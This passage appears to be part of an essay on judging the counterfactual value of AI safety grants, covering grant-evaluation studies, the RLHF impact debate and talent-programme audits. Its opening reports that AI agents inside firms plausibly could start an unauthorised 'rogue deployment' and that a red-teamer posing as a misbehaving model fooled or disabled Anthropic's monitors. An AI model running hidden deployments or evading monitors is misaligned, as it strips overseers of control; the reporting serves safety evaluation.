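METR also spent part of 2026 looking for weaknesses in firms' safety measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the firms used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these firms plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but it expected the risk to grow within months.

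A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes, and would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could. A real model would have been easier to catch, because models at the time had to reason in writing to do anything so difficult.

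Anthropic's staff could have done the same test, and perhaps they had, but they couldn't have compared four competing firms. Companies told METR privately about some incidents that they would be unlikely to share with a rival. A donor can therefore be more confident about c here than for a method that any firm could develop alone.

Still, all four firms agreed to take part in this research. A donor who assumes that firms will avoid a topic because it might embarrass them will sometimes be wrong, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's work on deliberately misaligned models showed.

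It is hard to predict which research will have no commercial use. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Paul Christiano spoke to thought that training from human feedback was impractical because people's judgements cost too much. The method was later used to train ChatGPT.

### Whether small teams have newer ideas

There is some general evidence that small teams do a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to know whether a piece of work opened a new direction or extended an old one, so they looked at what later work cited. Their measure of disruption is

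D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the older work. Then D is 0.4. A paper that everyone cites together with its predecessors has a D near −1. Papers that won their authors a Nobel prize are among the 2 per cent most disruptive on average.

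By this measure, 8.6 per cent of single-author papers were in the most disruptive 5 per cent of all papers, compared with 1.4 per cent of ten-author papers. The ten-author papers were more likely to be among the most cited. Small teams also drew on older and less popular research, and other people took longer to notice their work. Most of the difference in disruptiveness remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same people in teams of different sizes.

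This doesn't show that a small nonprofit's size would make its researchers more original, because the researchers studied were not assigned to teams at random. Someone with an unusual idea may struggle to find many colleagues who want to work on it, so the idea may determine the team's size. Comparing papers by the same person doesn't solve this problem, because one person can have both unusual and ordinary ideas, and may find fewer collaborators for the unusual ones.

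The study also applies poorly to AI safety. Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern, though this may be because their researchers publish mostly at conferences and the database contains only journals. Software projects did follow the pattern. The number of authors on a paper is also a poor guide to the size of their employer. Three people at Google DeepMind would count as a small team even though they could use Google's computers.

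The most worrying result for a donor is that, among papers supported by major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that teams may feel bound to do what they proposed. If that's the reason, a donor who wants new ideas should let researchers change their plans after they receive the money. Agencies may instead attract researchers with less unusual ideas. A disruptive paper also isn't necessarily useful, since many safety problems may need a large team to make a known method work reliably.

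### Successes chosen afterwards

Emergent misalignment and the time horizon are well known because they succeeded, so a donor can't use them to estimate the chance of success. Suppose a donor funds 20 projects at $2 million each, and one produces $50 million of benefit while the rest produce nothing. The multiplier is 25 for the successful project but only 1.25 for the full $40 million.

In *Regranting in 2026*, the funding platform Manifund describes one of its own grants. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 of its money to help start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus grew, merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been a stake in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all such grants.

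Comparing the successful grant with the whole budget is the right way to correct for picking out successes, and few funders do it. However, the calculation measures how much money Timaeus raised later, and a research group can be good at raising money without making AI safer. If Coefficient Giving would have spent the $160 million on other safety work, the gain is only how much more Timaeus achieves with it than that other work would have. The early grant was still a good bet if Timaeus needed it to survive and a better-informed funder was right to value the group so highly.

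### What depends on a firm's permission

The donor also can't assume that a firm will cooperate. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood could examine, and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the scope. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators gave OpenAI more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 verbatim. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so.

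The investigators' dependence on firms may also have affected what they wrote. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with firms and knew its report could discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for admitting the influence. Investigators may need to consider future invitations to keep receiving them, but an investigation shaped too much by that concern isn't worth having.

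A donation can pay for people who know how to investigate an AI incident thoroughly, but only the firm or a government can give them the access they need. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the powers of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. METR has also asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

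A donor should include the chance that the firm grants access when estimating a project's chance of success. Suppose a $2 million project would be worth $10 million if it got full access and succeeded. If the chance of access is 40 per cent, and the chance of success with access is also 40 per cent, the overall chance is 16 per cent. The expected value is then $1.6 million, which is less than the project costs. Work on downloadable models, like the experiments on Qwen, avoids the risk that a firm refuses access.

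### When a large effect is harmful

A multiplier can also magnify a mistake. The longest-running argument about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano worked on at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

He thought training on people's ratings was the simplest plausible way to align AI. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good. But better versions, such as debate between AI systems, also need models that can learn from expensive human judgements. Making the simple version work would let researchers study how it fails and build on it.

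His critics think this made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One of them estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable, mostly because of human feedback. This critic pointed out that the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up the method was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well. In the discussion of his essay, he also argued that the team behind ChatGPT would have used human feedback or something equally good without his work.

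The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with that. Christiano also guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and that his own work in those years had brought it forward by a few days. The critic thought the extra $10 billion would do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build human-level AI.

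If firms spend $500 million a year on safety and dangerous systems arrive two weeks sooner, the world loses about $19 million of safety work, nearly twice the benefit of the $2 million project at the start of this section. If they arrive three days sooner, the loss is about $4 million. Christiano thinks these losses are smaller than they look, because slower progress now leads to faster progress later, when companies catch up. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

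A few weeks after the essay appeared, the critic pointed to Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft had released, as new evidence. Sydney behaved so badly that he thought it couldn't be sold, and he believed Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, human feedback mattered more to ChatGPT's success than Christiano had acknowledged. But the critic's belief rested on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained the model, so the evidence is weak.

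Another critic argued that if someone else would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science is that something gets done sooner or differently. But the critic has a point that applies to any grant, because the uncovered share, c, multiplies the harm as well as the good. A donor who excuses a project's commercial side effects because a firm would have caused them anyway must usually reduce the estimated benefits by the same proportion.

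Human feedback may also hide problems. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of criticisms, includes the worry that it rewards a model for saying whatever people find convincing, even if it's false. Firms might then stop looking for faults that no longer show. Christiano thinks they would have hidden the same faults with cruder methods, and that researchers can still train models without human feedback when they want to study them. He's probably right about the cruder methods, since firms want polite chatbots and would use whatever methods they had. But that also means a grant to improve the method needs a better justification than being called alignment research. Christiano agrees, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their work would address.

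Safety work can also improve a firm's image more than its safety. The reader who objected to OpenAI's terms complained that the company took full credit for an independent investigation after restricting what the investigators could do. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and its isolation of models during tests. METR and Redwood didn't check these changes because they were outside the investigation's scope. If customers or politicians believe that independent experts have approved the changes, the investigation may reduce the pressure on OpenAI to make better ones. METR set out the limits on the second page of its report, but many people who hear about the independent review won't read that far.

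## How can an estimate be checked after the money is spent?

Suppose the donor pays for grant A, and two years later a large firm is using the nonprofit's method to check its models' written reasoning. The donor now knows that the method works and that somebody wanted it. But nobody can rerun those two years without the grant, so the donor still doesn't know what the firm would have used instead, and the uncovered share, c, is almost as much of a guess as it was before the project.

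The best substitute for observing what would have happened without the funding is to follow similarly strong applicants who were turned down for the same money. Funders create such a comparison group every time they reject applicants.

### Just above and just below the cutoff

A funder can compare the applicants who barely won funding with those who barely missed it. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because funders try to pick the applicants who would have done best anyway. Suppose a committee scores 100 applications and can fund 20. The 20th and the 21st may differ by only a tenth of a point because of one reviewer's mood. If people just above the line later do much more than people just below it, the money is probably the reason.

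In a regression discontinuity design, economists compare applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, adjusting for the tendency of higher-ranked applicants to do better. Sabrina Howell, an economist who has used the method on several American programmes, explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that whoever ranks the applicants must not also choose the cutoff. An official who knew that exactly two projects would win could move a favourite from third place to second.

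*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied every application for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

That doesn't mean a paper costs $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because researchers who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If so, the study mostly shows that f, the new-money share, was low. The comparison leaves out the papers a different scientist would have written with the other funder's money.

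*The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) found a larger effect in Switzerland. The study used 20,476 applications for project grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. It paired each winner with an unsuccessful applicant from the same year who had similar reviewer scores and a similar estimated chance of winning, rather than comparing only applicants near a cutoff. Winners published about one more article than their matches in each of the three years after the award, and their work was cited more.

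The Swiss foundation provides by far the largest share of universities' outside research money, so a rejected applicant has few other places to apply. That may explain much of the difference from the American result. However, pairing is weaker than a cutoff comparison, because a winner may be more ambitious than the applicant she is paired with in ways that neither scores nor career records show. Heyard also worked for the foundation.

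An AI safety project that only Coefficient Giving would consider funding is like the Swiss case, so its f is close to 1. A project whose team could also apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Anthropic's newly rich employees is closer to the American case. As more donors arrive, winning any one grant should make less difference to the winner.

### Small first grants

Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each narrow competition, such as one for solar-powered desalination, and a separate office decided how many would win. On average, 11 firms applied to each competition and fewer than two won.

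Howell (2017) reports in *Financing Innovation* that the first-stage grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, Howell (2014), put the chance at 10 per cent without the grant and 19 per cent with it, and found that more than two thirds of the increase came within two years. In a follow-up for the U.S. Department of Energy, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) estimates that winners had 19 per cent more employees and 15 per cent more revenue than they would have without the grant. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250 per cent.

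The second-stage grant was worth up to $1 million and had no detectable effect on jobs or revenue. It increased patents, but by much less per dollar than the first-stage grant. Second-stage applicants were too few for a cutoff comparison, so Howell compared winners with losers directly, which should have made the grants look better than they were. Nearly 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and a disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital. Each earlier award also reduced the effect of a new first-stage grant on patents by 20 per cent.

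This is a reason for a donor to prefer an organisation's first $150,000 to its second $1 million, other things being equal. They often aren't, because an energy start-up with a working prototype can attract investors, while a safety nonprofit with one has to find another donor. Raising venture capital also shows only that an investor was convinced, just as the $160 million Timaeus later received shows only that a funder was.

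These studies compare what winners produced with what the winners would have produced using whatever other money they could find, so they measure f and output per dollar together. They don't measure c, because they count a paper in full even if a rival was about to publish the same result.

Most of these studies also measure use only indirectly, through citations. An exception is a study of US Air Force competitions by Howell and three colleagues, which NBER summarises. Winning made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology when firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force needed, but had no measurable effect when the Air Force specified the technology tightly. This is close to measuring u for a safety grant, except that the Air Force was both the funder and the customer, so it knew what it had adopted, while a donor has to find that out from a firm.

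The effect of grants varies too much for a donor to use an estimate from another field. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grants to young medical researchers had no effect on their papers or citations. The largest effect its author found in other studies was in physics, where grant winners gained six more articles than rejected applicants over four years.

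### Seventeen programmes with no comparison group

AI safety has very little evidence of this kind, even for its talent programmes, the courses and fellowships that prepare people for safety work. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, only one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Donors had put at least $70 million into such programmes.

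The best-funded programmes didn't publish the best evidence. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, claimed that 25 per cent of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or say how it got the figure. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, replied that AI Safety Camp probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Funders may therefore know more than the audit suggests, but a donor deciding whether to give alongside them can't read those investigations.

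*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61 per cent of scholars were working full time on AI safety within five months, but it doesn't give the same figure for people MATS had narrowly rejected. If 55 per cent of them were doing the same, the programme added 6 percentage points, but if only 10 per cent were, it added 51.

Admitting people by lottery would be the most reliable test, but Kidd gave several reasons against it. MATS depends on volunteer mentors who want to choose the strongest applicants, its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he expects human-level AI within a few years. These are good reasons not to randomise the top of the list, but they don't prevent a programme from looking up what 50 rejected applicants are doing now. Thomas-Walters pointed out that this wouldn't disrupt any cohort.

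Kidd also argued that MATS mainly aims to get people into safety work sooner, so asking whether they would have got there eventually misses much of the benefit. But comparing admitted applicants with near-misses can measure speed too. If admitted applicants start their first safety job after eight months on average and near-misses after 14, the programme got people into safety work six months sooner.

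ML4Good, a training programme outside the audit, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had used only in a funding application. It said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### What a near-miss comparison would leave out

Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that a cohort of 15 exists mainly for its best three people, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. A study of the 15th and 16th applicants wouldn't measure the program's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Either could be right, and a cutoff study wouldn't show which. But a donor could use one to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, which is the decision marginal funding usually involves.

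Some rejected applicants also get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in one round said they had applied before. If many of the narrowly rejected applicants in the comparison group join the next cohort, they receive the same training, and the programme looks less effective than it is.

Competition for jobs can cause the opposite error. Suppose ten people just above the cutoff and ten just below it compete for the same ten jobs. Each group would get five jobs without the programme, but with it the admitted group gets eight and the rejected group gets two. Comparing the groups gives a 60-percentage-point gap in employment, yet the field employs ten people either way, so the offset share, s, is 1. Howell looked for a similar problem among the energy firms and found no sign that the winners had hurt the losers, but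 nobody has checked for it in AI safety.

Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the programme's graduate hadn't applied. If the runner-up was nearly as good and would otherwise have gone into banking, hiring the graduate added little. If the employer would have left the post empty, s is close to zero.

### Asking people what they would have done

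Programmes that discuss their counterfactual impact at all usually ask their own participants about it. In a MATS survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, since it could be said of almost any publication.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. According to the audit, MATS's alumni survey had a response rate of 46 per cent. If 100 people receive a survey, 46 reply and 36 of those say the programme mattered, the true share of the 100 who think so could be from 36 to 90 per cent, depending on what the other 54 would have said.

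Even honest grantees have reasons to overstate the effect. They may be grateful or want another grant, and people tend to remember the route they took more clearly than the alternatives. Thomas-Walters notes that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have found their own way into the field. In the NIH study, many applicants would presumably have predicted disaster if they lost, but losing reduced their publications by about one in 15.

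The grantee is usually the wrong person to ask about c, because a nonprofit's director doesn't know what Google DeepMind has on an internal server. Someone at the firm might know, but a firm that wants good publicity may exaggerate how much it was already doing.

If a donor does ask, an estimate of when the work would otherwise have happened is more useful than a yes or no. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus said that something like its research programme would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year. If "probably" means 80 per cent, the delay is 12 months and the work stays useful for 36, then c is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 12/36), or 0.47. This is still one person's opinion, but a donor can use it in the formula and compare it with what other people say.

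Another possibility is to survey researchers before they receive any money, when they have no grant to justify. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American professors hypothetical grants of random sizes and lengths, and asked how each would change their research. Because the grants were assigned at random, differences in the answers came from the grants and not from the kind of person who wins them. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 per cent changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. A safety funder could also vary the amount at random, for example by asking some researchers what they would do with $200,000 and others what they would do with $1 million, though the answers would still be predictions of their own behaviour.

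### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that 30 per cent of near-misses are still doing safety research after 18 months, and a programme hopes to show that it raises this to 50 per cent. Chance alone will make two small groups differ. The usual standard is a study that would find a real difference of that size 80 per cent of the time, and would find a false one only 5 per cent of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then

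n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.84 comes from the two standards. With shares of 0.3 and 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 people in each group. Smaller effects need far more people, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

| Share still doing safety research | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% rises to 75% | 15 |
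| 30% rises to 50% | 90 |
| 30% rises to 40% | 350 |
| 30% rises to 37% | 710 |

The audit gives cohort sizes of 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, 30 for ARENA and 60 for MATS, although Kidd describes a typical MATS cohort as more than 100. Only some of those people are near the cutoff. A programme with 15 such people per round and two rounds a year would take three years to reach 90. A full cutoff study needs more than 90 people, because it must also estimate how much of the difference comes from the scores.

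The last row is there because effects in other fields have been about that small. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* found that NIH fellowships raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The effect can look bigger when measured by publications. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that the same kind of fellowship increased publications by 20 per cent over five years.

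No single safety programme could detect a rise of 7 points, but many might if they pooled their records. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If a third of them were near a cutoff, the pooled records would include roughly 670 to 830 people in the admitted group from that year. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using the data, and they would have to agree on what counts as a safety job.

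A small study is still useful if the donor doesn't treat it as conclusive. Suppose the donor thinks it equally likely that the programme raises the share of people who stay in safety research from 30 to 50 per cent, or that the share is 40 per cent with or without the programme. In a study, eight of 15 admitted people are still in safety research, compared with five of 15 applicants who narrowly missed admission. That result is about 1.8 times as likely if the programme works, so the donor should raise the probability that it does from 50 to 65 per cent. The difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the programme doesn't work.

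### Following the projects a fund rejected

A fund that considers dozens of proposals a year can use the applicants that nearly got money as a comparison group, which a donor who makes one $1 million grant doesn't have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund should be able to list these applicants easily, because its recommenders already draw a value curve for each applicant.

Suppose a fund narrowly rejects 20 projects. Eighteen months later, it spends an afternoon emailing the applicants and learns that 12 of the projects have raised the money elsewhere. That suggests an f of about 0.4 (8 of 20) for the projects the fund narrowly accepted.

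The eight projects that never got funded are the best available evidence about c, because they show what happens without the grant. The fund can wait three years and see whether anyone else produced their results. If someone did in two of the eight cases, after a year on average, the estimated q is 0.25 and c is about 0.83. With only eight projects, the true q could easily be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.65, which would put c between 0.57 and 0.98. q is also probably higher for the funded projects, because the projects that every donor turned down may be ones that no firm wanted to do either.

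### Looking for the result in firms' documents

Large AI firms publish papers, safety policies and system cards (descriptions of the tests a firm ran on a new model). A donor can search these for the project's method to help check the first half of u, the chance that somebody uses the result. In its paper on emergent misalignment, for example, OpenAI credits the outside team that discovered the effect.

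A search can miss real use, since a firm may adopt a method without announcing it. It can also find use that doesn't matter. A system card that mentions an outside test in its last paragraph is much weaker evidence than one that describes how the test delayed a release. Neither system card shows what the firm would have used otherwise, so a mention can't be evidence for c.

The donor should decide in advance what would count as adoption, such as "a large firm runs this test before releasing a model, by the end of 2027". Suppose a fund makes 20 grants, assuming each has a 50 per cent chance of adoption, and public documents later show three adoptions. Even if firms kept half of their adoptions secret, the true number would be six, fewer than the ten the fund expected, so it should lower its estimate of the chance of adoption.

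### Writing down what the firms will do

The input that lowered grant A's estimated value most was the guess that a firm had a 90 per cent chance of producing the same result within six months. A donor can write that guess down before making the grant, with a date and a description of what would count as the same result. Delaney and colleagues' 2024 forecast of which topics firms would neglect was wrong about deliberately misaligned models, but because they published it, others can learn from the mistake.

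If a firm hears about a grant and drops its own study, a forecast that the firm would do the work will look wrong, even if the firm would have done it without the grant. The most informative forecasts are therefore about proposals that the donor turned down and nobody else funded. Someone who doesn't know the forecasts should judge the outcomes, because people can disagree about what counts as "the same result".

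One wrong forecast is weak evidence of a bad estimate, since forecasts made at 90 per cent should be wrong one time in ten. But if a donor gives firms a 90 per cent chance of producing each of ten results and they produce only five, the donor has probably been overestimating q. With a q of 0.5 and the same six-month delay, c for grant A would be 0.58 instead of 0.25. The grant's estimated effect would rise from 0.08 to about 0.19, just above grant B's 0.168.

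The donor would have to allow for results that firms produced but kept private. An outsider would conclude that the forecast was wrong about these, even though a firm might already be using them in its own models. After a year or two, a researcher at the firm may be willing to confirm that a method exists, once it no longer gives the firm a competitive advantage.
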